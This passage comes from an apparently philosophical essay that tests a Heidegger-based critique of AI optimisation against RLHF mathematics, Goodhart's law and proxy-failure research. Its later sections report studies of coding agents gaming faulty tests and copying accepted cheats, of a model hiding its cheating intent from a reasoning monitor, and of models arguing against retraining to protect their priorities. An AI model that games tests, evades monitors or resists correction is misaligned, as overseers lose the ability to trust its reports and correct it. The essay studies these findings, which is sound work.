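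People also wrongly blame Dreyfus for predicting that no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old at chess. Martin and Williams (2025) trace this story in *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)*. Dreyfus had only reported that one program lost to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960. He did lose to a program himself in 1967. He had classed chess as an "uncomputable" game, but he allowed that a digital computer could in principle solve any problem whose data and rules were explicit.

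Martin and Williams also explain what Dreyfus missed. He knew that no machine could search every line of play in chess. He doubted that programmers could make up for this by writing down experts' rules of thumb, because experts cannot fully state what they know. Deep Blue's designers got around this by storing 700,000 grandmaster games. When a position had come up before, the program gave extra credit to moves that strong players had chosen and won with, so no grandmaster had to explain why a move was good. Language models take this much further by learning from what people have written. Dreyfus may have been right that experts can't put their skill into rules, but wrong to infer that computers could not acquire much of it.

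Dreyfus later made a different argument about neural networks. In Brey's account, a network has to identify which past experiences are relevant to a new case. Someone who has only eaten apples indoors, for example, still knows that they are edible outdoors. Dreyfus suspected that a network could generalise this well only if it had a brain's complexity, a humanlike body and something like a childhood, but language models now do so without a humanlike body or anything like a childhood.

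Shakeri avoids most of these mistakes by granting that the engineering works, but he repeats one. Image generators have sometimes drawn trousers with three legs. Shakeri cites research that traces this error to how the models assemble pictures from small patches, each of which fits its neighbours. He takes the error as a sign that the model has no world in which trousers are for wearing, and says that more data and larger architectures will not resolve the deficiency in principle. But image generators make such errors much less often than they did a few years ago. He could reply that they still have no world, but that would mean the three-legged trousers were never evidence that they lacked one.

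### Does human feedback produce an average voice?

According to Shakeri, RLHF mathematically penalises idiosyncratic and abrasive answers, so the model always speaks in the "leveled-down average voice of the public".

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to write to a bereaved friend. Answer A recommends a short, plain note and answer B a long letter full of memories. Of 100 raters, 60 prefer A. The reward model fits these ratings when the gap between the two scores satisfies $1/(1+e^{-\text{gap}}) = 0.6$, which gives

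$$r(A) - r(B) = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.405$$

Developers then train the chatbot to earn a high reward, but subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model. A number called $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. If the original model gave each answer half the time, and $q$ is the new probability of answer A, training looks for the $q$ that maximises

$$0.405\,q - \beta\left[q\ln\frac{q}{0.5} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{0.5}\right]$$

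The part in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The expression is largest when $\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = 0.405/\beta$, so the odds of getting answer A are $1.5^{1/\beta}$ to 1. At $\beta = 1$ the odds are 1.5 to 1, and the chatbot gives answer A 60 per cent of the time, as often as the raters would choose it. At $\beta = 0.1$ the odds are about 58 to 1, and the chatbot gives answer A about 98 per cent of the time.

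Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove the general version of this result in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* and report that developers usually set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. With no penalty, a chatbot that maximised reward would always give the answer most raters preferred, even if they split 51 to 49. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), who give this example in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case "preference collapse" and show that it can happen even when the reward model represents the raters perfectly.

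A chatbot trained with a small $\beta$ gives the majority's preferred answer nearly every time, much as some electoral systems give nearly every seat to a party with 60 per cent of the vote. If training averaged the two answers, the chatbot would recommend a medium-length letter with a few memories in it. Shakeri's comparison with squared error, which led the shop's model to predict a 1 o'clock delivery that never came, therefore doesn't apply.

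The text the original model learned from can also outweigh a majority of raters. If the original model had given answer A only 1 per cent of the time, the same training at $\beta = 0.1$ would raise this to about 37 per cent, and the minority's preferred answer would still be the usual one.

Shakeri could, however, get something close to his levelled-down voice from the same formula, because pairwise comparisons can favour an answer that few people like best and few like least. Suppose there is also an answer C, which recommends a shop-bought card with a printed verse. Forty raters rank the note first, the card second and the letter last. Another forty rank the letter first, the card second and the note last. The other twenty like the card best and split evenly between the note and the letter. The card beats each of the other answers 60 to 40, so it gets the highest score. If the original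 model gave all three equally often, then at $\beta = 0.1$ the chatbot recommends the card about 97 per cent of the time, although only one rater in five likes it best.

Developers can change how strongly the majority dominates. Slocum and colleagues split the KL penalty into two parts, one that keeps the chatbot close to the original model and another that rewards it for varying its answers. If $p$ is the share of raters who prefer an answer, the chatbot's probability of giving it becomes proportional to

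$$\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta/\alpha}\,p^{1/\alpha}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's probability and $\alpha$ is the weight on variety. At $\alpha = 1$, with equal starting odds, the note and the letter go back to 60 and 40 per cent. When they asked a conventionally trained model for stories about a doctor and a relative, it often reused the same name for the doctor. Raising the ordinary temperature setting made the stories more varied but filled them with non-words, whereas their method added variety with much less damage.

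Slocum and colleagues got their best results between the usual method and full proportionality ($\alpha = 1$), because quality fell when they increased variety further. They suggest that some disagreement among raters is error, which majority rule helps to filter out. Xiao and colleagues added a different variety term and reduced the mismatch between two models' answers and the reward model's preferences by 29 and 41 per cent. So developers can preserve much of the raters' disagreement, but they have to decide which disagreements to keep.

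### How uniform are the answers?

The calculation shows what training would produce if it worked perfectly, while Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured the answers of real models in *Artificial Hivemind*. They gave each model 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each, turned every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the lists. A similarity of 1 means that two answers are the same, and answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When a model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote an identical motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

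In the best-known example of the Artificial Hivemind, 25 models wrote metaphors about time, and the answers appeared to form two groups, one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and found a river in 80.5 per cent of 750 answers. Weavers appeared in 13.6 per cent, less often than sculptors and pickpockets, and the answers also included many rarer images. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

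Schaeffer and colleagues' more serious objection is that two answers to the same request share a subject and a format, so they will look alike even if their ideas differ. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32 per cent still scored above 0.8 for similarity. Pairs in the original study passed that mark two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. But neither team asked people to write metaphors for comparison, so nobody knows how many of 750 people would also have chosen a river. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real.

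Neither study shows that human feedback caused the uniformity. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reviews more direct evidence. In that work, RLHF reduced variety both among answers to one question and across different questions, and models that had not yet had such training gave more varied answers. But other studies found that the chat format also reduces variety, and that models trained on preferences do better when researchers count only the variety among good answers. Human feedback is probably part of the cause, but there is no good estimate of how large a part.

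Jiang and colleagues asked 25 people to judge each item and found that reward models' scores matched human ratings less well where people's tastes differed, even when the answers were of similar overall quality. In the example of the bereaved friend, the reward model represented the 60 to 40 split among raters, but a real reward model may not.

Majority rule arguably suits Shakeri's reading better than averaging does. Heidegger's "the They" is what one says because people say it, such as "time is a river", rather than an arithmetic mean of everyone's opinions. Shakeri could drop the word "average" and keep most of his comparison. He would find it harder to keep the suggestion that optimising for human preferences must produce this voice, since developers can weaken it by changing $\alpha$ or $\beta$. He might answer that a chatbot is still calculating when it matches how often it uses clichés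 to how many people prefer them. That reply would bring back claim 3, along with the worry that no improvement to a system could count against that claim.

### Discounting and mortality

Shakeri also writes that designers include the discount factor to make an infinite sum converge and "not to model mortality". He concludes that an agent has, in effect, infinite lives and "calculates without stakes".

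Suppose that the cleaning robot counts every point at full value, however late it comes, but that after each step there is a 1 per cent chance that its run ends. It gets $r_0$ for certain. It gets $r_1$ only if it survives the first step, which has a probability of 0.99, and $r_2$ only if it survives two steps, which has a probability of $0.99^2$. Its expected total is

$$r_0 + 0.99\,r_1 + 0.99^2\,r_2 + \dots$$

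This is the discounted sum with $\gamma = 0.99$. The expected number of steps in a run is $1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots = 1/(1-0.99) = 100$, though half of all runs end within 69 steps. As long as the robot's behaviour doesn't affect the chance of ending, the expected undiscounted total equals the discounted total over an endless run for every way it could behave, so the same behaviour is best in both cases.

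The discount also affects how the robot spends its time. Suppose it can either pick up a crumb for 1 point now or spend 60 steps crossing the house to a pile of dust worth 50 points, and has time for only one of them. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the pile is worth about 27 points, so the robot should cross the house. With $\gamma = 0.9$, which corresponds to an expected life of 10 steps, the pile is worth less than a tenth of a point, so the robot should take the crumb. Shakeri writes that awareness of death creates urgency because time is limited, and a short expected life has a similar effect on the robot's choices. He also follows Heidegger in describing death as certain yet indefinite. The end of the robot's run is likewise sure to come eventually but could come at any step.

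The remark about infinite lives is also misleading. Training does repeat the task many times, but the robot's total in one run doesn't include points from the next, so coming back adds nothing to that total.

Shakeri may be right about why many designers discount, but the mathematics has more to do with mortality than he allows. His better reply is that a probability of termination puts nothing at stake for the system. When a run ends, some points disappear from a sum and the system resets. A person who steps back from a cliff is afraid of dying, and no number in the robot's equation represents that fear. Economists use the same formula for people who may die before they spend their savings and for people who are just impatient, so nobody can tell from the formula alone whether anyone's life is at risk.

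That is a good reply, but it also prevents Shakeri from using the discount factor as evidence. If the formula fits both a mortal agent and an immortal one, it can't show whether anything is at stake for the robot. He needs a separate argument that nothing is, and he has one in his comparison with the zebra, whose brain minimises error as part of a life the zebra can lose. The discount factor adds nothing to that argument, and it is irrelevant to the chatbot above, because the reward model there gives one score to a complete answer and the calculation has no discount factor.

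### Can a trained system question its objective?

Shakeri writes that AI systems "can only ever optimize the objectives they are given." But the objective used in training need not be the goal that a system learns. A training algorithm uses the reward to adjust the numbers inside a network, and the finished network may contain nothing that represents the reward. A robot trained with a reward for collecting dust will go on cleaning after its makers remove the device that counted the dust.

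Suppose that in every home used for training, most of the dust collects on dark rugs. A robot that looks for dust and a robot that looks for dark rugs will earn about the same reward, so training does little to favour one over the other. If a family with a spotless dark rug and a dusty pale floor buys the robot that looks for dark rugs, it will brush the rug. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation and have produced it in simple video games. It differs from reward hacking, in which the system does earn a high score.

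Shakeri's sentence is therefore false if it means that a trained system always pursues the objective its designers chose. This does little to show that a trained system can question its goal, though. The robot that looks for rugs has the wrong goal, but it never questions whether rugs are worth brushing. To answer Shakeri, someone would have to show that training can produce a system that objects to a goal.

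Language models do produce such objections. They decline tasks, point out that an instruction rests on a mistake, and suggest that a person should decide instead. When researchers told models in some experiments that further training would change their priorities, some models argued against the training in their written reasoning, and some behaved in ways that might have protected those priorities. A chatbot may also advise a family against using a points system to decide which grandparent to visit at Christmas. These examples bear on Shakeri's claim that AI systems cannot recognise when a problem should not become an optimisation problem.

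This evidence has limits. Developers train models to refuse some requests, so a refusal can be the behaviour that earned a high reward. A model that resists new training may only be preserving what it learned in earlier training, just as a sales manager might object to this year's targets because she prefers last year's, without questioning the use of targets. The advice about the grandparents is harder to explain this way because it concerns whether to keep score at all, but the model may have learned it from similar things people wrote.

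Shakeri's most general reply would be that none of this is questioning in Heidegger's sense. For Heidegger, anxiety arises when a person's everyday involvement with the world breaks down and their projects lose their significance. A chatbot's objection is a likely continuation of a text, and Shakeri could call it *Gerede* (idle talk) about questioning.

Schuering and Schmid defended Dreyfus in a similar way in *What Can Computers Do Now?* (2024). A driverless car that has to choose between hitting a person and hitting a pole would usually hit the pole, which looks like ethical reasoning. They argue that the car only mirrors the effect of such reasoning, because engineers wrote the choice into it. They conclude that AI has not completely disproved Dreyfus, but admit that his statements are hard to refute because they are so open-ended. His 1965 claims were easier to refute because they were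 about specific tasks, such as translation and chess.

Shakeri complained that the triage algorithm had no standpoint from which to notice that cutting costs was the wrong aim. Suppose a newer system outputs a warning that its ranking denies care to expensive patients and that a doctor should review it. The hospital can then stop using the ranking, whether or not the system felt any anxiety. If Shakeri replies that the warning was not real questioning, he can no longer use the lack of real questioning to explain why patients come to harm. His argument that only someone who can suffer the consequences should make an irreversible decision may still be right, but it is about who should be responsible, and it would hold even if the system's warnings were excellent.

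The reply also raises a difficulty about people. A nurse might calmly refuse an order because the hospital's manual forbids it, without any sense that her projects have lost their basis. If she has questioned the order, questioning doesn't require anxiety. If she hasn't, much ordinary human dissent fails the test too. Shakeri can say that she could have felt anxious, since he claims only that people are capable of anxiety. The difference between her and the triage system would then be what she might have felt on another occasion, which the hospital could not detect by comparing their objections.

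## Is the critique only Goodhart's law in other words?

Shakeri expects engineers to explain his triage algorithm by saying that somebody gave it the wrong objective, and he replies that this is true but incomplete. The obvious objection is that the explanation is complete, because whatever is right in the critique already belongs to the theory of proxy failure, which economists, statisticians and computer scientists have developed since the 1970s without Heidegger. With this theory, engineers can distinguish several causes of failure, roughly estimate its size, identify harmless proxies and find possible repairs. If the critique only redescribes failures that the theory already explains, an engineer loses nothing by ignoring it.

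### What Goodhart said

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, remarked in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. Davies explains in *goodhart as epistemologist* that Britain's money supply had kept a fairly stable relation to prices and economic activity, but the relation broke down when the authorities targeted the money supply, hoping to steer prices and activity. The better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a later paraphrase, which Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

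Strathern's wording seems to condemn every target, which brings it close to the critique. Davies thinks Goodhart can't have meant that. A thermostat measures the same room temperature it controls, and the temperature remains a good measure. Anyone trying to eliminate smallpox can count infections. Central banks have mostly stopped targeting the money supply and now target inflation itself, which brings other problems but not this one. Goodhart's remark is about people who target one thing because they believe it is related to another. Claim 3, that better methods refine the calculation without leaving it, applies to the thermostat as much as to the money supply, so it is much broader than Goodhart's law.

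### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

In regressional failure, people who select for an imperfect proxy also select for its errors. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but even among the very tallest, the best few players are probably not the tallest. Manheim and Garrabrant think no inexact measure can avoid this.

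Extremal failure happens when selection reaches conditions in which the old relation between the measure and the goal no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Someone who has learned from ordinary days how much damage to expect at each reading will then underestimate the damage from the worst storms.

In causal failure, changing the proxy does not affect the goal. Manheim imagines a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and therefore gives marks for the number of questions asked. The students ask more questions, including many that disrupt the lesson.

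Adversarial failure involves somebody else with different aims. The usual example, which may not be true, is that the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. The cleaning robot that empties its dustbag and picks up the same dust again exploits its reward in the same way.

### The best of a thousand

An example shows how much value can be lost by relying on a proxy. Suppose a family chooses among 1,000 cleaning routines for its robot. Each routine has a true value $V$, which is how much the family would like the result, but the family sees only a score $M = V + E$, where $E$ is an error. $V$ and $E$ are independent, and each follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

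The scores are more spread out than the true values, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24, so the winning score averages about $3.24 \times 1.41 \approx 4.6$. The expected true value behind a score $m$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid M = m] = m\,\frac{\text{Var}(V)}{\text{Var}(V) + \text{Var}(E)} = \frac{m}{2}$$

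The winner is therefore worth only about 2.3. That is half its score, and less than the 3.24 the family would have got by choosing on true value. It is still far better than a routine picked at random, which is worth 0 on average. With a better proxy, one whose typical error is half as large, the formula gives a winner worth about 2.9.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional failure the easiest kind to beat, since anyone who knows how noisy the scores are can correct them with Bayes' rule. Here that means halving each score. The correction keeps the family from expecting too much, but the same routine still ranks first.

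In this example, searching more routines always helps. The winner among a million would score about 6.9 and have a true value of about 3.4. This result depends on the errors following something like a bell curve, which makes very large errors extremely rare. Suppose instead that the error is always at least 1 and exceeds any larger number $t$ with probability $1/t^2$. One routine in a hundred then has an error above 10, and the largest error among 1,000 routines is typically around 40, while true values rarely exceed 3. The routine with the largest error, perhaps one that fools the dust sensor, almost always gets the top score, and that score is almost useless for estimating its true value.

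The winner's expected true value falls below 0.1 with 1,000 routines and below 0.01 with a million, so the family would do better to search only ten routines. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves a general result of this kind. If errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest scores. The effect is very weak when errors are normally distributed. If the true values have the thicker tail, the highest scores come mostly from true value and the problem largely disappears.

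An engineer could therefore measure how often the family's sensor makes large errors, and use the result to decide how far to trust the top score. Shakeri's account of enframing gives her no reason to measure this.

### From disappointment to harm

A proxy that delivers half of what it promised is disappointing, but the family is still better off for using it. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) try to say exactly when a proxy does worse than that. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward, and they show that this condition is extremely strict. If a system can choose any random mixture of behaviours, the condition holds only when the two rewards are rescaled copies of each other or when one of them is constant, whatever the system does. This is because an expected total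 is a weighted sum of how often the system does each thing in each situation. When two sets of weights differ, some change in behaviour will usually raise one sum and lower the other.

By that standard almost every reward that anyone has written is hackable, including many that work well. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) finds the definition too restrictive and starts instead from a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some ordinary behaviour. In the notation of *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), such a proxy is hackable if

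$$J_r(\pi^*_{\tilde r}) < J_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $J_r$ is the expected true reward, $\pi^*_{\tilde r}$ is the behaviour that maximises the proxy, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the ordinary behaviour. The condition means that people would have done better not to optimise at all. Neither version of the thousand routines meets it, because the winner is never worse on average than a random choice.

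Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true reward changes as optimisation continues. Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so a 6-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these to train smaller reward models as proxies. They then optimised a language model from the GPT-3 series against each proxy while tracking the scores the large reward model gave its answers. Those scores rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy's scores kept rising.

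One of their methods was to generate $n$ answers and keep the one that the proxy liked best. They measured how far this took the chatbot from its original behaviour by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, and found that the true score followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at $d = \alpha/\beta$. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for $n$ up to 1,000, where $d$ is about 2.4, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger proxy models and more training data improved the true score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance.

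Gao and colleagues point out that independent, normally distributed errors could not have made true value fall, because with such errors a higher proxy score always means higher true value. They attribute the fall mainly to extremal failure. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy will keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

Trade-offs can also make a proxy harmful, even without random error. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) examines when this happens. In one of his examples, the true value of a world is $x + y$, where $x$ is happiness and $y$ is beauty. Neither can fall below 0, and limited resources mean that $2^x + 2^y$ cannot exceed 20. The best possible world has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Suppose beauty is hard to measure, so people maximise happiness alone. They end up with 4.25 of happiness and no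 beauty. The total falls from 6 to 4.25 if they started with 3 of each, but rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25, if they started with 2 of each.

The model behind this comes from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), which shows that when proxy optimisation converges, every feature the proxy omits ends up at its lowest possible level. This happens because moving any resources left in such a feature to one the proxy counts would raise the score. Neth adds a condition he calls Actual Balance, which is roughly that some uncounted feature is above its minimum today and no gain elsewhere could make up for its falling to that minimum. If the condition holds, maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than when they started, but otherwise they may end up better off.

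His result is useful against claim 2, the complaint about putting values on a single scale. Actual Balance requires only that some states of the world are better than others. True value need not be a number, and there can be pairs of states that nobody can rank. Someone who thinks friendship and money have no common measure can therefore accept the whole argument and explain the harm done by a friendship score without mentioning enframing.

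Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) reach a harsher result in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They suppose that training guarantees close agreement between an AI system's values and people's, and ask whether the system's values could still be catastrophic. Values are catastrophic in their sense if optimising for them ever harder drives human value to its lowest level, whatever the starting point and method. In their example, a system controls two switches at a railway junction. People give the four possible settings values of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, the last being a crash. The system agrees about the first three but gives the crash a 1, so it crashes the trains.

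Cross and colleagues prove that in any finite world where people consider no state perfect, wrongly valuing a single state is enough to make a catastrophic proxy possible. Twenty on/off switches have more than a million settings, and the system would have to be right about all of them to rule this out. However, this is a worst-case result. It shows that a catastrophic proxy exists, but does not establish how often training would produce one or whether the system would ever be powerful enough to reach the state it wrongly values. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rightly notes that stronger optimisation does not always reduce what people care about and that not every proxy becomes harmful.

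### Agents that cheat on tests

Gao and colleagues did not think the models of 2022 were capable enough to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and they warned that their curves might not hold once models were. Coding agents now exploit proxies often enough that researchers classify the cases. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) matches the variants of Goodhart's law to what such agents do, and cites 2,243 recorded runs with hollow implementations, which satisfied an automatic checker and little else. Penalising cheating can make the problem worse. In 2025, Baker and colleagues added a monitor that read a model's written reasoning to the training reward. Under strong optimisation, the monitor's verdict became another proxy, and the model kept cheating but stopped writing down that it intended to.

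In the largest recent study, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. The agents received programming problems in which one test was faulty and every correct program failed it. Vaid instructed them not to bypass tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed or reporting the faulty test, or cheat by writing code that gave the wrong answer the test expected.

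Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of the lone agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When Vaid removed it from the team instructions, 4 of 68 did.

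Cheating then spread. Once a team's shared record contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those whose record held only honest work. Rejecting the cheats gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. When the record had no labels, a warning from an honest agent cut the number who cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. When the system had already accepted the cheat, 82 per cent still cheated after a warning.

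Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one bad test, so the percentages may not carry over to other work. Proxy failure explains why there was something to exploit, since code could pass the tests without being correct, but not why cheating spread from one agent to the next. To explain the spread, Vaid draws on social psychology research finding that people break a rule more readily when they see others break it with approval.

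Vaid tested whether approval mattered by changing only the label on the same piece of code. Adding one line, which stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance, reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent. Heideggerians might recognise "the They" in the agents' copying, because the agents did what one does. The comparison is apt, but it would not have let anyone predict that reduction.

### Triage, arrests and clicks

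Shakeri supports his claim that the technical account is incomplete with three short cases, for which he gives no data. They are the triage algorithm, a predictive policing system that maximises arrests and keeps sending officers to over-policed neighbourhoods, and a social media feed that maximises engagement and ends up favouring divisive, infuriating posts because they get the most clicks. All three are easy to describe in terms of the theory of proxy failure.

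The triage algorithm fits Neth's model. A good hospital cares about its patients' health and its costs, but the objective includes only costs. Health is an uncounted feature, so the algorithm sacrifices it wherever doing so saves money. The theory predicts that the patients whose treatment costs most will suffer, and that other uncounted things, such as pain and waiting times, will get worse whenever relieving them is expensive. If the hospital adds health to the objective, the pattern should change.

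Arrests depend on how much crime there is and where the police are. Suppose two neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime, and every patrol makes two arrests a week wherever it goes. By habit, the police send six patrols north and four south, and make twelve arrests in the north and eight in the south. A model that uses arrests to measure crime therefore rates the north as worse and recommends eight patrols there. The next week, the police make sixteen arrests in the north and four in the south, which seems to confirm the rating. They could expose this causal failure by dividing arrests by patrols, which gives two in both places, or by sending some patrols out at random.

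The feed combines two mechanisms. Among ordinary posts, people probably click more on what interests them, but the posts with the highest click rates may be the ones that make people angry, which would be extremal failure. Publishers notice what does well and write angrier headlines, which is adversarial failure. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) argues that the online environment and current business practices make such failures worse. A company could test this explanation by asking users the next day whether they were glad to have seen a post. If the explanation is right, the gap between clicks and answers should widen as the feed optimises harder for clicks.

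These translations do more than rename the cases, because each identifies something to measure and could turn out to be wrong. For example, patients with expensive illnesses might do no worse than others, or arrests per patrol might be higher in the north.

### What the translation leaves out

Shakeri also calls the triage algorithm a category error because it treats human care as a problem of allocating resources. The theory of proxy failure has no counterpart to this complaint. But a hospital with ten beds and twelve patients has to allocate the beds somehow, so the complaint must be that some ways of allocating care fail to respect the patients. That may well be true, but it needs an argument about respect, which the triage example doesn't supply.

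Another part of the critique falls outside Goodhart's law and is easier to defend. Every result so far assumes a true value and measures how far the proxy departs from it. But suppose the hospital's owners wanted lower costs and did not care who bore the consequences. Then the algorithm's proxy matched their goal, and calling the objective misspecified would misrepresent a conflict between owners and patients as a technical mistake. Shakeri is right that the engineers' explanation is incomplete in that case, though a trade unionist could make the same criticism without Heidegger.

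Sometimes a proxy has no settled goal to diverge from. Manheim lists this among the main reasons metrics fail, and gives the example of a committee whose members want different things. Schools are supposed to prepare children for jobs, make them curious and make them informed citizens, and no test score could track all three when they conflict. He recommends discussion, compromise and aiming for something acceptable to everyone rather than the best.

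Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, takes this much further. Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, he holds that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, so there are no correct weights for a reward function to approximate. Engineers can avoid choosing weights by listing the options for which every alternative that is better in one respect is worse in another. But a system that acts must pick one option from the list, and Spizzirri argues that this requires a hidden weighting, an arbitrary choice or a human decision. If Berlin is right, engineers can't measure how far a reward is from the true weighting, because no true weighting exists.

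This gives claim 2 some of the support it lacked in Shakeri's paper and goes beyond Goodhart's law, but it doesn't depend on Heidegger. Spizzirri also disagrees with claim 3, because he objects to specifications that stop changing in response to what they govern, not to specification itself. A hospital that revised its triage rule every month with its patients would meet his standard, even though it still relied on calculation.

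Some of the critique is not about proxies. One concern is that something would be wrong even if there were no gap between the reward and its target. Another is that people will adopt the score as their own standard, which the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture. Neth thinks, however, that even value capture is often bad because of proxy failure.

### Does the missing objection explain anything?

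Shakeri says the engineers leave out the system's inability to recognise when optimisation itself is inappropriate. That could be a cause of the failures, a basis for predicting them, or only a description of the systems that fail.

An absence can be a cause. If a ship hits a rock at night with no lookout on deck, the missing lookout is part of the reason it sank. Similarly, the triage algorithm did harm because of its objective and kept doing it because nothing objected. But a lookout doesn't need to care about the ship in any deep sense, and a radar alarm might have worked as well. The triage algorithm needed only something to alert a doctor. As a cause, then, the missing objection is a missing safeguard, which engineers already know how to describe.

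A prediction would have to distinguish systems that fail from systems that don't, and Vaid's results show why it is hard to derive one from Shakeri's account. Adding one accepted cheat to the record raised cheating from 9 to 86 per cent for the model gpt-4.1, and from 17 to 58 per cent for gpt-5.6-terra. Shown such a cheat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. None of these models has a mortal body, so on Shakeri's view they all lack Care equally, and a lack they share cannot explain why they behaved so differently. Vaid suggests that differences in alignment training may partly explain it.

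The comparison is limited because the instructions invited agents to stop and explain, and noticing a broken test is a smaller step than asking whether anyone should want the program. Vaid also cites a study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5, so how the models rank may depend on the setting. Shakeri could retreat to the claim that no system will question a task unless its instructions allow it to, which researchers could test.

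People also game measures, which is a problem for the account. Neth describes an academic department that counts publications as a sign of good research, and whose members end up flooding journals with variations on the same paper. These academics are mortal, and most of them presumably care about their subject. Since the same failure occurs with and without Care, the lack of Care does not produce it. Shakeri would answer that the academics can at least feel uneasy about what they are doing, but that capacity does not prevent the failure.

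That leaves a description, but one that draws attention to a judgement the theory of proxy failure takes for granted. One of Neth's remedies is to stop optimising when things start to get worse. This works only if somebody can tell that things are getting worse without being able to measure it, and Neth admits that this is often hard. In the example of the thousand routines, the true values were given. In a hospital, someone has to notice that the patients the algorithm turned away are coming back sicker, and see this as a reason to stop even though costs are down. Shakeri thinks only a being with something at stake could do so. He hasn't shown that, but engineers who call the objective wrong are relying on this kind of judgement, and a formula that starts with $V$ does not explain how they make it.

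## Is measuring a value a way of dominating it?

Heidegger thought that modern technology makes demands on things, as a power plant does on the Rhine, and he called this challenging-forth (*Herausfordern*). Shakeri finds a parallel in attention, the step in which a language model calculates how much each word in a text bears on the word it is processing. The model has a list of numbers for the current word, called a query, and a list for each of the other words, called a key. To compare a query with a key, it multiplies their matching entries and adds the results, so a query of (2, 1) scores 6 with a key of (3, 0) and 3 with a key of (0, 3). In Shakeri's reading, the query interrogates the keys, "demanding relevance" from them. But judging things by a standard chosen beforehand need not force anything out of them. A tailor judges sleeves this way when she holds two against an arm to see which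 fits better.

Describing measurement as domination makes a comparison sound like an act of force. Critics of reward functions can conclude too quickly that someone who has put a number on a value has mastered it. Several steps lie between measuring a value and mastering it, and people can stop at any of them.

### From a pain score to a dismissal

A nurse asks a patient to rate his pain from 0 to 10, and he answers 7. She has measured something that matters to him. When she visits him before a patient who answered 4, she has ranked the two patients. Neither act diminishes him, and without the number he might have waited longer.

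The hospital's accountant then decides that lowering one patient's pain by one point for a day is worth £40, which puts pain on the same scale as everything else the hospital pays for. The ward manager announces that average pain must fall below 4 by June. The score is now a target, and nurses may start coaxing patients into saying 3. The manager gains control over the nurses by tying their pay to the average. If she can also dismiss any nurse whose patients report too much pain, without giving reasons or hearing an appeal, the nurses are at her mercy.

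Each step required a new decision that could have gone differently. A hospital, for example, can use pain scores for decades without putting a price on them.

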